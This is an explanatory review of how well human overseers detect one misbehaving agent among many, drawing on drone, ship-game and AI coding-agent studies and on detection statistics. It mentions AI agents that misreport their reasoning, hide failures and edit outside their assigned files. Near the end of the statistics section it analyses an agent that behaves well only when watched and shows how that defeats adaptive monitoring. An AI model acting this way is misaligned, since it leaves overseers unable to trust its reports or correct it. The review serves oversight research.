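# How well human overseers detect one misbehaving agent among many

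## What is the overseer's task, and how is success measured?

One person often supervises many automated agents. These may be drones shown on a map, robots in a search team, or AI software agents, which are programs in which a language model repeatedly plans a step, acts on a computer and observes the result. The supervisor mostly watches and occasionally decides whether to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a primary way to reduce risk and expects overseers to watch for anomalies and intervene. How often they would catch an anomaly depends on exactly what they have to find and how many agents they are watching.

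One person might watch twenty coding agents work on a company's software. Each agent has instructions to edit only the files in its own folder. Nineteen nearly always comply, though each slips occasionally. The twentieth slips more often, changing a line in another agent's folder about once an hour and then returning to its job. Any one of these edits could pass for a sensible shortcut. The person is the *overseer*, who can report or stop an agent. The twentieth agent is the *deviant agent*, whether the cause is a fault, an intruder or a goal of its own, and the others are *normal agents*. The *set size*, or N, is the number of agents the overseer watches, here twenty.

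### Noticing, attribution and motive

The overseer might do well at one part of this task and badly at another. She may notice that something is wrong because the software has stopped working. Identifying which of the twenty agents broke it, called *attribution*, is harder. Deciding whether that agent has a bug or is acting maliciously is harder still, and probably requires a different kind of evidence. Suspicion alone only lets her stop all twenty agents, which is disruptive, while attribution lets her stop one. Her judgment about the agent's motive helps her decide whether she can safely restart it.

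Studies often mix these tasks, although performance can differ widely between them. Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, showed 50 online volunteers videos of six simulated drones flying as a swarm, one of them with a degraded motor. In one scenario, 51% of participants picked out the local group that contained the failed drone, and 11% identified the drone itself. Yet participants rated the identification at 3.75 on a five-point scale where 4 meant "easy". Each drone keeps resetting its velocity to the average of its own and its neighbours', so one bad motor pulls the neighbours off course as well. This is probably part of the difficulty, because several drones look wrong at once.

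In some swarm experiments, participants don't have to identify the misbehaving robot. In *Is something amiss?* (2021), they watched 21 simulations, each 30 seconds long, and estimated how much the swarm had degraded. In *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms* (Bullock, Noyes and colleagues, 2023), participants had to detect degraded behaviour in a simulated search-and-rescue swarm and then classify the cause as faulty or malicious robots. Both tasks were challenging, and accuracy varied with the kind of degradation. Someone who judges a swarm's overall health well may still be unable to identify the robot harming it or explain why it is doing so.

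The difficulty of the task also depends on the kind of deviation. Some deviations are a single obvious act, such as deleting the customer database, which an overseer can recognize from one look at the log, provided they look. The coding agent above is harder to catch because no single edit proves anything. The overseer has to notice its total, such as nine stray edits in a day when each of the other agents makes one or two. Adding up many observations of an agent, each too weak to be conclusive alone, is called *evidence accumulation*, and it requires the overseer to remember which agent did what.

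In *How history trails and set size influence detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2022) had participants steer a ship in a computer game. Each time the participant moved, six numbered, computer-controlled ships moved too. One of the six was hostile and either closed in on the participant's ship or copied its movements. On average, one in four moves of every computer-controlled ship departed from its programmed pattern, so a single move was weak evidence. Participants could watch for up to 35 moves before naming a ship. They correctly identified both the ship and its behaviour on 62% of trials, compared with about 8% expected from guessing.

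Those participants saw every ship's real movements, but an overseer of software agents often relies on the agents' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and in which agents concealed failures in their reports.

### Why a hit rate is not enough

Psychologists score tasks like this with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every agent, normal or deviant, gives the overseer some evidence of wrongdoing, and that the amount varies by chance. Deviant agents give more on average, but some normal agents give more than some deviant ones. The overseer reports an agent when the evidence passes a threshold called her *criterion*. Reporting a deviant agent is a *hit*, and failing to report one is a *miss*. Reporting a normal agent is a *false alarm*, and not reporting one is a *correct rejection*.

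Suppose three overseers each watch twenty agents for 100 shifts, with one deviant agent in every shift. Each overseer then judges a deviant agent 100 times and a normal agent 1,900 times. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Overseer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 380 | 1,520 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
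| B | 50 | 50 | 88 | 1,812 | 1.68 | 0.84 |
| C | 80 | 20 | 1,520 | 380 | 0.00 | −0.84 |

The *hit rate* (H) is the share of deviant agents that the overseer reports, and the *false-alarm rate* (FA) is the share of normal agents that she reports. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from deviant agents and the average evidence from normal ones, in standard deviations. The number c gives the place of the criterion relative to the midpoint between those two averages. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, set out the standard formulas:

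d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. For overseer A, d′ is therefore 0.84 − (−0.84), or 1.68. The value of c is positive when an overseer is reluctant to report and negative when an overseer reports readily. For convenience, the formulas assume that the evidence from both kinds of agent follows bell curves of equal width, which may not hold in practice.

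A and C have the same hit rate, 80%, but C reports 80% of agents whether or not they have misbehaved, so she would do just as well without observing them. Readers of a study that published only the hit rate could not distinguish A from C. B separates deviant from normal agents as well as A does, but catches far fewer deviant agents because B requires more evidence before reporting one. A better display might raise sensitivity (d′) for either A or B. If B's employer made it clear that a wrong report does little harm, B's hit rate and false-alarm rate would both rise, with no gain in sensitivity.

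Nartker and colleagues studied inattentional blindness, the failure of busy people to report a plainly visible object that they did not expect. In earlier experiments, researchers asked people whether they had noticed anything unusual and took "no" to mean that they had seen nothing. Nartker and colleagues added trials with no unexpected object, so that they could also measure false alarms. In their fifth experiment, 71% of the people who were shown the object said they had noticed something, as did 7.2% of those who were not. That works out at c = 0.45 (and, by the same formulas, a d′ of about 2.0), so people as a group leaned towards saying no. In another experiment, a red line appeared beside a cross for a fifth of a second. Of those who denied noticing anything, 63.6% then correctly said which side the line had been on, compared with 50% expected by chance. Each person contributed only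 one such trial, so the figures describe the group and not any individual, and the task was very different from supervising twenty agents for a shift. Still, the results suggest that an overseer who fails to report a misbehaving agent may have picked up something and not thought it enough to mention.

Many experiments closer to the overseer's job cannot measure false alarms. In the ship game, every trial contained a hostile ship. Participants could answer that nobody was hunting or shadowing them, but that answer was always wrong. The 62% figure therefore has no corresponding false-alarm rate and shows only how well people pick the culprit when there is certain to be one.

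The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per agent or per shift. Overseer B's rate is under 5% per agent, but with nineteen normal agents on every shift, that comes to nearly one wrong report per shift. An experimenter who counted shifts instead of agents would publish a much higher rate for the same behaviour.

### Four sources of difficulty

The number of agents obviously matters. With twenty agents, one person must divide their attention among all of them, and each can produce a lot to review. Mitchell and colleagues argue that software agents generate written reasoning, tool choices, tool inputs, plans, exchanges with other components and finished content faster than a person can meaningfully review them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include "oversight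 that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that concern them.

Weak evidence makes the task harder because the overseer has to check the same agent repeatedly and keep a tally in her head. With more agents, she has more tallies to keep and longer gaps between checks.

The share of reports that are correct also depends on *prevalence*, the share of cases in which a deviation is present. In the table above, 5% of agents are deviant, and 80 of overseer A's 460 reports are correct, about 17%. If a deviant agent turned up only once in ten shifts and A's skill and criterion stayed the same, she would make about 406 reports over 100 shifts, of which 8 would be correct. With 98% of her reports wrong, whoever receives them may well stop reading them. This calculation doesn't include any effect that rarity has on how carefully people look.

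The remaining difficulty is that detection tends to fall as a watch goes on, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Rare deviations and long watches usually occur together, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the combination as an open research problem. According to its *Cognitive Science* agenda, a human auditor may see a stream of data that is "nearly all fine", which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch rare failures.

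### Where the evidence comes from

No body of research covers all four difficulties with the kind of agent that now matters most, so the evidence has to come from several related fields.

Simulators in which one person supervises several vehicles most resemble the overseer's job. Participants follow drones or ground robots on a map and correct them when they go wrong, often alongside other duties. But problems in these simulators tend to be frequent. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) had novices monitor three or six simulated robots, and every five seconds another robot left its route. That puts participants in a very different state of mind from an overseer who has seen no problems all week. In half of the conditions, a warning in a side list also marked the robot, which removed most of the search. The overall rate of problems was the same for three robots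 as for six, so each robot in the larger group went wrong half as often. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from either set size or prevalence per robot.

Swarm studies deal directly with one bad member among many, but participants often answer questions about the group as a whole. The clips can also last only thirty seconds, which is too little time for participants to tire.

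Laboratory work on moving objects is much more tightly controlled. In the usual experiment, multiple object tracking, an observer tracks a few dots among other moving dots and then says whether a particular dot was one of the targets. As Patton and colleagues point out, the experimenter identifies the targets in advance. The method therefore measures how many objects a person can follow at once, but doesn't test whether they can find one that behaves oddly. The ship game does include that search, with untrained participants who watch at most six ships.

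Research on camera monitoring, where people watch several video feeds for events such as theft, is useful for understanding long watches and rare events. But the event is typically a single visible act, and the people on screen come and go, so the viewer has little chance to gather evidence against any one of them over time.

There are few direct experiments with AI software agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory, qualitative study of software developers, describes the wider literature on overseeing AI as either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of "mostly artificial verification tasks", and says research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. The existing experiments mostly concern the quality of an agent's work rather than the detection of one misbehaving agent among many. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw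 agents that wrote code, some of it with silent defects. They tested the code and looked over its results, but none of their checks could have revealed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed flat from task to task while their detection of defects varied greatly, so an overseer's confidence is a poor substitute for counting hits and false alarms.

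## How many observations would a perfect observer need?

An overseer can miss a deviant agent because she overlooked evidence or because there was too little of it. If the twenty coding agents have worked for only a few hours, the deviant agent's stray edits may look no worse than another agent's chance errors. To tell these cases apart, psychologists compare people with an *ideal observer*, a calculation that uses every observation correctly and so sets an upper limit on how well any person could do with the same evidence.

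### Watching every agent equally

Suppose the overseer reviews each agent's work once an hour and gives it a suspicion score. A normal agent's scores are random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1). The deviant agent's scores are drawn from a curve with the same spread but a higher average, δ (delta), written N(δ,1). The examples below use δ = 0.3, and their figures are calculated from this model, not measured. At that gap, one score from the deviant agent is higher than one score from a normal agent only about 58% of the time.

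Averaging helps because chance variation cancels out. The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, while the gap between the deviant agent and a normal one stays at δ. Sensitivity is the gap divided by the standard deviation:

d′ = δ√n

Doubling sensitivity therefore takes four times as many observations. The formula can also be used to compare people with the ideal observer. Someone who reaches a d′ of 1.5 on evidence that would give the ideal observer a d′ of 3 has done as well as an ideal observer who saw only a quarter of that evidence.

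The observer also needs a criterion. If she allowed a 5% false-alarm rate for each of nineteen normal agents, she would have a 62% chance of making at least one wrong report. To hold the chance of any false alarm near 5%, she can set each agent's false-alarm rate at 0.05/N. For a hit rate H, the number of observations she needs of each agent is then:

n = ([z(H) − z(0.05/N)] / δ)²

With twenty agents and an 80% hit rate, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.0025) is −2.81. She needs a d′ of 3.65, which takes (3.65/0.3)², or about 148, observations of each agent. The same arithmetic gives these figures for other set sizes:

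| Agents (N) | False-alarm rate per agent | d′ needed | Observations per agent | Total observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.49 | 69 | 69 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 3.42 | 130 | about 1,300 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 4.13 | 190 | about 19,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.73 | 249 | about 249,000 |

The number of observations needed per agent grows slowly with the number of agents. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 less than doubles it, because the tail of a bell curve thins out so fast that a slightly stricter criterion removes most of the extra false alarms. For a large number of agents N, the required strictness grows roughly as √(2 log N), using natural logarithms. *Sequential Analysis in High Dimensional Multiple Testing and Sparse Recovery* (2011) shows that a method that fixes its observations in advance cannot reliably find deviations smaller than this same quantity. The number of observations needed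 grows with the square of this quantity, or roughly as log N per agent and N log N in total.

It's the total that causes trouble, since an overseer's working day doesn't get longer when her employer adds agents. Suppose she can make 1,000 observations and shares them equally:

| Agents (N) | Observations per agent | Hit rate, with a 5% chance of any false alarm | Correct choices, if one agent is certainly deviant |
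|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 66% | 90% |
| 20 | 50 | 25% | 60% |
| 50 | 20 | 4% | 21% |
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 8% |

When the number of agents rises from ten to twenty, the share of deviant agents that the perfect observer catches falls from two in three to one in four, even though her attention is unlimited. The last column shows an easier task, in which she knows that exactly one agent is deviant and names the one with the highest average. The ship game is closer to this easier task, so its scores probably overstate how well people detect deviant agents.

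If the deviant agent halves its misbehaviour, so that δ falls to 0.15, the overseer needs four times as many observations, both per agent and in total.

### Returning to the most suspicious agent

Dividing observations equally among agents wastes some of them, because an agent with a clean record gets as much attention as one that already looks suspicious. Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959) studied how an investigator should use early results to choose what to examine next. As evidence accumulates, she has a better idea of which explanation is true and can choose the observations that best test it. Statisticians call this *adaptive sampling*.

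Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, give the example of searching for a coin that favours heads among coins that favour tails. The searcher flips one coin repeatedly, adding one point for heads and subtracting one for tails. If the score falls below zero, she drops that coin and starts again with another. If the score reaches an upper limit, she declares that she has found the coin. She drops most of the wrong coins after only a few flips.

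This rule is a form of the *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM. In *Quickest Search Over Multiple Sequences*, Lai, Poor and colleagues (2011) proved that it makes the best trade-off between errors and observations when the searcher can watch one source at a time. She keeps updating the probability that the current source is deviant, moves on when it drops below its starting value, and stops when it passes a high threshold. The proof assumes an endless supply of sources, so she never returns to one she has dropped. It also covers a finite group if she treats a revisited source as new, which Lai and colleagues say suits a controller with limited memory. The rule is therefore attractive for a human overseer, who would need to remember only one number.

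The saving can be large. Malloy and colleagues separate the cost of finding a suspect from the cost of confirming it. Both costs depend on D, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is the average weight of evidence in one observation. For two bell curves a distance δ apart, D is δ²/2, or 0.045 in this example. If π is the share of agents that are deviant and ε is roughly the chance of naming a normal agent, the leading terms in their results are:

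finding ≈ 1/(πD), confirming ≈ log(1/(πε))/D

With one agent in twenty deviant and ε at 5%, that comes to about 440 observations for finding and 130 for confirming. A real search would probably take somewhat longer, because the first term is exact only for very weak evidence and very rare deviants. Still, a total near 600 is about a fifth of the roughly 3,000 observations needed when twenty agents get equal shares. The adaptive search also continues until it names someone, while the equal-share plan misses 20% of deviant agents. Malloy and colleagues found that the penalty for fixing the number of observations in advance grows as log(1/π), which is about 3 when one agent in twenty is deviant and about 7 when one in a thousand is.

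Software could do better by remembering every agent's record. Cohen and Zhao (2014), in *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection*, considered a finite group containing exactly one deviant. After each observation, their rule ranks the agents by accumulated evidence, then examines either the top suspect, to confirm its guilt, or the runner-up, to clear the others, depending on which would identify the deviant faster. When observations of both kinds of agent follow bell curves of equal width and there are more than two agents, as here, the rule always examines the top suspect. The search stops once the top suspect is far enough ahead of the runner-up. Chernoff's test sometimes picks among the remaining agents at random, and in those cases Cohen and Zhao's rule did better in simulations with five processes. They suggest that random picks waste observations on agents the evidence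 has already cleared.

In their analysis, if watching the top suspect is the better choice, the expected search time approaches the time needed to confirm one suspect, however many agents there are. This holds only as the tolerated error approaches zero, when confirming takes so long that the search beforehand adds little to the total. It would not hold for the coding agents. At δ = 0.3 and a 5% error, finding the suspect takes most of the observations.

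Cohen and Zhao also looked at the case where the observer knows only an upper limit on the number of deviants. She can still find the deviants quickly, but she cannot know that she has found them all until she has checked the rest, which takes time proportional to the size of the group. Catching a misbehaving agent therefore takes much less time than confirming that the others are behaving properly.

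An overseer who always observes the most suspicious agent might stay with the wrong one for a long time. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe a fix from earlier work that slightly raises the suspicion score of every unobserved agent at each step, so that even an agent with a good record is eventually observed again. The best size for this increase is hard to work out, but in practice small increases have done better than none.

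Some adaptive methods need very little calculation. In sequential thresholding, described by Malloy and colleagues, the overseer takes one observation of an agent and drops it as a suspect if the result is below the median for normal agents. Otherwise she takes two fresh observations, then three, and so on, dropping the agent the first time its result falls below the median. She needs to know how normal agents behave, but not exactly how the deviant one does. *Quickest Search over Multiple Sequences with Mixed Observation* (2013) describes another approach, in which a single observation can combine several sources. For coding agents, the closest equivalent might be to test the shared software first and look for the agent that broke it only if the test fails.

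### Misbehaviour that starts midway

So far the deviant agent has been deviant from the start. An agent might instead work properly for weeks until an intruder takes it over, and its long good record would then make the change harder to detect. After 500 normal observations and 100 deviant ones, averaging all 600 gives a d′ of only 1.2. The last 100 alone would give 3, but the overseer doesn't know when the deviant behavior began.

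Judging each agent by its latest action alone avoids this problem, but Halme and Koivunen note that such a rule can be very slow to detect small changes. The cumulative-sum test is a better compromise. For the bell curves here, each new score x updates a running total W:

new W = the larger of 0 and (old W + 0.3x − 0.045)

The term 0.3x − 0.045 is the logarithm of how many times more likely a deviant agent is to produce that score than a normal one. While an agent behaves normally, W drifts down by 0.045 per observation on average and keeps returning to zero. After the agent turns deviant, W climbs by 0.045 per observation on average, and the test raises an alarm when W passes a threshold b. Because W can never go below zero, months of good behaviour can't offset later evidence of deviance.

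Halme and Koivunen give the theory behind the threshold b. On average, at least e^b observations pass before a false alarm. When false alarms are rare, the delay in detecting a real change is about the logarithm of that interval, divided by D. An overseer who accepts one false alarm in 10,000 observations of a single agent will detect a change after about log(10,000)/0.045, or 205, observations.

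With many agents, the overseer can keep a running total for each one and raise an alarm when any total passes the threshold. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (Tartakovsky, 2023) describes this method for cases where one unknown stream changes. If the overseer observes every agent once per round and still accepts one false alarm per 10,000 rounds for the whole group, the delay rises to about 270 rounds for twenty agents and 360 for 1,000. Each round now requires N observations, though, so the total number of observations again grows roughly as N log N.

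An alternative is to add all the agents' totals together and raise an alarm when the sum is high. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) compared this method with using the largest single total, on ten data streams. The largest total was faster when one or two streams had changed, and the sum was faster when three or more had. The largest total is therefore the better choice for detecting one deviant agent, and unlike the sum, it also shows which agent is the suspect.

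A perfect observer can still miss short episodes. If a coding agent misbehaves for 100 observations and then stops, its total rises by about 4.5 on average. The threshold for twenty agents in the example above is 12.2, so the alarm would usually not go off.

### When nearly every agent is normal

Most of overseer A's reports were wrong because deviant agents were rare, and the same can happen to a much better detector. Suppose an overseer watches 1,000 agents, one of them deviant, with a 90% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. Her d′ is 3.3, far better than most people manage on difficult tasks. She wrongly reports 2% of the 999 normal agents, which is about 20, and reports the deviant agent 90% of the time. The chance that any agent she reports is the deviant one is therefore:

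0.9 / (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4%

People who look only at the 90% and the 2% tend to expect a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the deviant agent was to begin with. This mistake is called the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the point to software that watches for attacks on computers. He concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate rather than the hit rate limits such systems.

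The overseer could make her criterion stricter. For half of her reports to be correct at the same hit rate, she would have to cut her false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.09%. With δ = 0.3, that takes around 215 observations of every agent instead of 124, which adds 91,000 observations across the group.

Checking the reported agents again takes far fewer observations. If she makes 124 fresh observations of each of the 21 or so agents she reported, the second check takes about 2,600. On average, about 0.4 of the 20 normal agents would still be reported, and about 67% of her final reports would be correct. She would catch the deviant agent less often, because it must now fail both checks, which happens 81% of the time. The calculation assumes that the second set of evidence is independent of the first. Looking again at the same edits, or asking a colleague to, wouldn't give the same benefit.

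*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma for security teams. Acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

The overseer could also set her criterion by the share of reports she is willing to get wrong. Statisticians call the expected share of wrong reports the *false discovery rate*. Halme and Koivunen describe a simple way to control it when the observer knows how common deviations are and when they tend to begin. She calculates each agent's probability of being deviant and reports only the agents above a shared threshold, such as 90%. On average, no more than 10% of her reports should then be wrong.

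In practice, the overseer rarely knows how common deviant agents are. Heydari and Tajer point out in *Quickest Search and Learning over Multiple Sequences* that the best search rule depends strongly on this number. Malloy and colleagues are less concerned about a wrong estimate. In their search, overestimating how common deviants are raises the error rate roughly in proportion. Underestimating is safer, because it lowers the error rate and adds little to the length of the search unless the estimate is far too low.

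### What happens when the assumptions fail

Halme and Koivunen warn that an optimal test can perform much worse when the data depart even slightly from its assumptions. Three departures seem especially likely for someone watching AI agents.

Observations of the same agent often depend on one another. A coding agent that misreads its instructions may make six stray edits in a row, which together amount to one piece of evidence. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with each further step, n scores carry about as much information as n/3 independent ones. The 148 observations per agent needed for twenty agents then become about 440. An observer who treats the scores as independent will also report too many normal agents, because she will greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence from a run of bad scores.

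Agents can also depend on each other, as the sources do in *Quickest Search and Learning Over Correlated Sequences* (Heydari and Tajer, 2019). In the drone swarm, one bad motor pulled the neighbouring drones off course, so treating each drone's path as separate evidence would have been a mistake. Twenty coding agents might all score badly on the same afternoon because the company changed its software. Comparing each agent with the group's average that day would remove the effect of a shared cause like this, but not the effect of damage that spreads from one agent to its neighbours.

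Differences among normal agents are a more serious problem. One might have good reason to touch other agents' files more often because it handles a messy part of the software. Suppose the long-run averages of normal agents are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the deviant agent's average is equally uncertain around 0.3. More observations give a more precise estimate of each agent's average, but the overseer still can't tell whether a high average comes from misbehaviour or from the job. However long she watches, d′ cannot exceed 0.3/0.1, or 3. An 80% hit rate with twenty agents requires a d′ of 3.65, so the best she could achieve is about 58%.

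An observer who knows what is normal for each agent can judge each one by its own standard. Huang, Cohen and Zhao (2017), in *Active Anomaly Detection in Heterogeneous Processes*, developed an efficient search rule for groups whose members differ. An agent's history can supply the standard if the agent was behaving properly when the record began; otherwise its misbehaviour would become part of the standard.

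The hardest case is a deviant agent that behaves well when someone is watching. The search rules of Lai and colleagues and of Cohen and Zhao assume that a source produces the same kind of evidence every time it is observed. If an agent can always tell that it's being observed and acts normally at those times, δ is zero in everything the overseer sees, so d′ stays at zero no matter how many observations she makes. If it recognizes half of the observations, the average gap she sees is half as large, so she needs about four times as many observations. If it recognizes 90%, she needs about 100 times as many.

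Adaptive sampling could make this worse. An agent that behaves well when watched soon lowers its suspicion score, and the cumulative-sum search then moves on to another agent. Checking at random times would help if the agent uses the overseer's schedule to work out when it's being observed. Recording everything and reviewing a random sample later would probably help more, because the agent would have no live observation to detect. The agent might still behave well whenever it knows it's being recorded. It would then do no harm where it's recorded, but the overseer would learn little about how it acts elsewhere.

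## Can people add up weak evidence against one agent while watching several?

A perfect observer would catch the coding agent that makes stray edits by keeping a running score for each of the twenty agents. A human overseer has to track those scores in her head as new work arrives. The ship game is the closest laboratory test of whether people can do this.

### The ship game in detail

In Patton and colleagues' game, the participant could move her ship up, down, left or right, at most once a second, and the six other ships moved whenever she did. A *shadowing* hostile ship copied her moves, and a *hunting* one took whichever move brought it closest to her. Of the five normal ships, three headed for fixed points that the participant couldn't see, and two patrolled rectangular routes. One move in four departed from a ship's pattern, and these departures were the game's *noise*.

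The participant's own moves therefore worked as small experiments. If she moved left and ship 4 did too, that was slight evidence of shadowing. If she then turned upwards and ship 4 did too, the evidence was stronger. An overseer can similarly test software agents, for example by changing a shared file and watching which agent reacts, but she usually has to rely on what they do unprompted.

Participants had to make at least five moves before answering, and then learned only whether their answer was right, not which ship had been hostile. The first experiment had usable data from 33 participants, who played 36 trials each. Their 62% score counts only answers that got both the ship and its behaviour right. They used fewer than half of the 35 moves available.

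On half of the trials, each ship left a *history trail*, a line joining its last nine positions. Accuracy was 66% with trails and 57% without. Participants took almost the same number of moves either way, 15.5 with trails and 15.8 without, so the trails helped them get more information from each move.

When participants named the right ship, they also named the right behaviour 92% of the time, which implies that they found the right ship on about 67% of all trials. Most of their errors therefore came from naming the wrong ship. But they had only two behaviours to choose between and had seen both demonstrated, whereas judging why a software agent misbehaves is much more open-ended.

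People detected hunting much less often when the hostile ship started far away, but starting distance made little difference to how often they detected shadowing. Patton and colleagues point out that a distant hunter barely has to change course as the participant moves, so it looks like a normal ship sailing in a straight line. It turns more sharply only once it is close. A misbehaving software agent might be similarly hard to spot until its own aim requires different actions from its assigned job.

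### Three, six and nine ships

In a second experiment, another 33 people played the game with either three or six computer-controlled ships. Patton and colleagues reported accuracy of 58% with three ships and 47% with six. They give the accuracy expected from guessing as 16% and 8%, but don't say whether they had already subtracted it from the reported scores.

The 58% and 47% scores probably include correct answers expected by chance, because participants played equal numbers of trials at each set size and the average of the two scores, 52.5%, is close to the 53% correct in the whole experiment. Subtracting the chance levels leaves 42% and 39%, a loss of only three points. Yet the statistical tests, which used scores with chance subtracted, found a large effect of set size. Each person played only 18 trials at each size, so random variation would have hidden a true difference of three points.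 These results don't fit together well, and the real loss could be larger.

Subtracting chance is also a rough correction for guessing. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, their raw scores mean they knew it on about 50% of trials with three ships and 42% with six.

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Set Size in a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, tested this again with three, six or nine ships and 35 new people. Raw accuracy was higher with fewer ships, but accuracy above chance did not differ significantly. Their statistical model estimated a loss of about one percentage point per added ship, which was not distinguishable from zero. They subtracted slightly too much for chance with six and nine ships, but that would have made any loss look larger.

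Participants may have made up for the extra ships by watching for longer. They took 15.3 moves on average with three ships, 17.5 with six and 19.8 with nine, an increase of 29% from three ships to nine. Over the same range, an ideal observer who sees every ship on every move would need roughly 50% more moves to stay 95% accurate, so participants adjusted in the right direction but probably not enough. An overseer can compensate this way only if she has time to wait, and the deviant agent keeps working in the meantime.

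Patton and colleagues suggest a less encouraging explanation for the flat result. Three ships may already have overloaded people's *working memory*, the small store in which they hold and compare information for a few seconds, so adding more ships would do little further harm. Overall accuracy fits this explanation, since it was only 53% and did not exceed 61% for any number of ships tested.

The four experiments below all used the same 25% noise.

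| Experiment | People | Ships | Fully correct | Average moves (35 allowed) | Correlation between moves and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History trails, 2022 | 33 | 6 | 62% | about 16 | 0.21 |
| Trails and set size, 2022 | 33 | 3 or 6 | 53% | 15 | 0.12 |
| Decision aid, 2023 (trials without the aid) | 126 | 6 | about 50% | 20 | 0.33 |
| Set size, 2024 | 35 | 3, 6 or 9 | 53% | 17.5 | 0.57 |

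### Finding a chaser among moving objects

The number of objects mattered much more in experiments on chasing. *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (Gao, Baker and colleagues, 2019) studied scenes in which one moving object, the "wolf", pursues another, the "sheep", among distractors. According to Patton and colleagues, accuracy in these experiments fell from about 90% with three objects to 50% with six.

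One reason for the steeper fall may be the number of possible chases a viewer has to consider. Any object could be chasing any other, so three objects give 6 possible chases and six objects give 30. In the ship game, the participant knows that her own ship is being chased, which leaves one possible chase for each other ship. The same difference could matter with coding agents. An overseer who wants to know which of twenty agents is damaging which other agent's work has 380 possible pairs to consider, but only 19 suspects if she already knows whose folder has been damaged.

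Gao and colleagues explain how people cope with so many possibilities in terms of two processes. A fast search covers all the objects at once and picks out movement that looks goal-directed. The viewer then attends to selected candidates from this search and works out what they intend. Their model of these processes starts from an ideal observer and adds realistic limits on perception, attention and memory. It accounted for human performance in several studies.

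Other chasing experiments also suggest a slow, selective stage. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* (2013) found that accuracy and response time depended on the number of objects, and took this as a sign that viewers check objects one after another. Patton and colleagues think most people in the ship game began by watching every ship and narrowed their focus as evidence came in, though the team had no data on where people looked.

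If overseers work this way, a deviant agent has to look odd at a glance before anyone starts adding up evidence against it. The ship game and the chasing scenes make this easier because purposeful movement tends to catch the eye. Log entries don't move, so an overseer reading them may have no equivalent of the fast first search and would have to rely entirely on the slow second stage.

The chaser may also be harder to identify than its victim. In *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, participants looked for the chasing object or the chased one on separate trials, and were better at finding the chased one. If the same is true of software agents, an overseer might notice whose files keep breaking before she notices which agent is breaking them. But the participants were judging discs moving on a screen, which is weak evidence about software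 agents.

### How much evidence the participants had

A simple calculation suggests that the ships' moves contained enough information to tell a shadowing ship from a normal one, so a low score probably has another cause. A shadowing ship copies about 75% of the participant's moves. If a normal ship matches 25% of them by chance, and each move is independent of the others, then over 15 moves the shadowing ship matches 11.25 times on average and the normal ship 3.75 times, a gap of 7.5. The standard deviation of each count is √(15 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 1.68, so the two averages are about 4.5 standard deviations apart.

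An observer who counted every match and named the ship with the highest count would pick the right one about 99% of the time. Participants watched fifteen moves and found the right ship about 67% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the observer who counted every match would reach 67% after two or three moves.

However, the 25% assumption overstates how well the perfect counter would do, because normal ships travel in straight runs. If the participant keeps moving left while a patrolling ship is also heading left, that ship may match her ten times in a row by coincidence, and the ten matches amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Hunting adds another problem, because a normal ship may approach the participant just to reach a destination behind her.

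A real program provides a better benchmark. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes one that kept two counts for each ship, one of moves that fit shadowing and one of moves that fit hunting, and highlighted the ship with the highest count. It was right 87% of the time on average. In simulations with simple steering patterns, its accuracy levelled off at 94% after about 24 moves.

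Without the program, participants gave a fully correct answer on about half of the trials, which implies that they found the right ship on about 54%. That corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3, compared with about 2.5 for the program. Because d′ grows with the square root of the number of observations, participants did about as well as the program would have done with a quarter of its evidence. The program only counted and had no special knowledge of where the normal ships were heading, so an ideal observer would presumably have beaten it.

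### Why so much of the evidence goes to waste

Participants might have stopped too early, forgotten what they had seen, or remembered it but combined it badly. Each explanation would require a different remedy, and the experiments provide some evidence for choosing between them.

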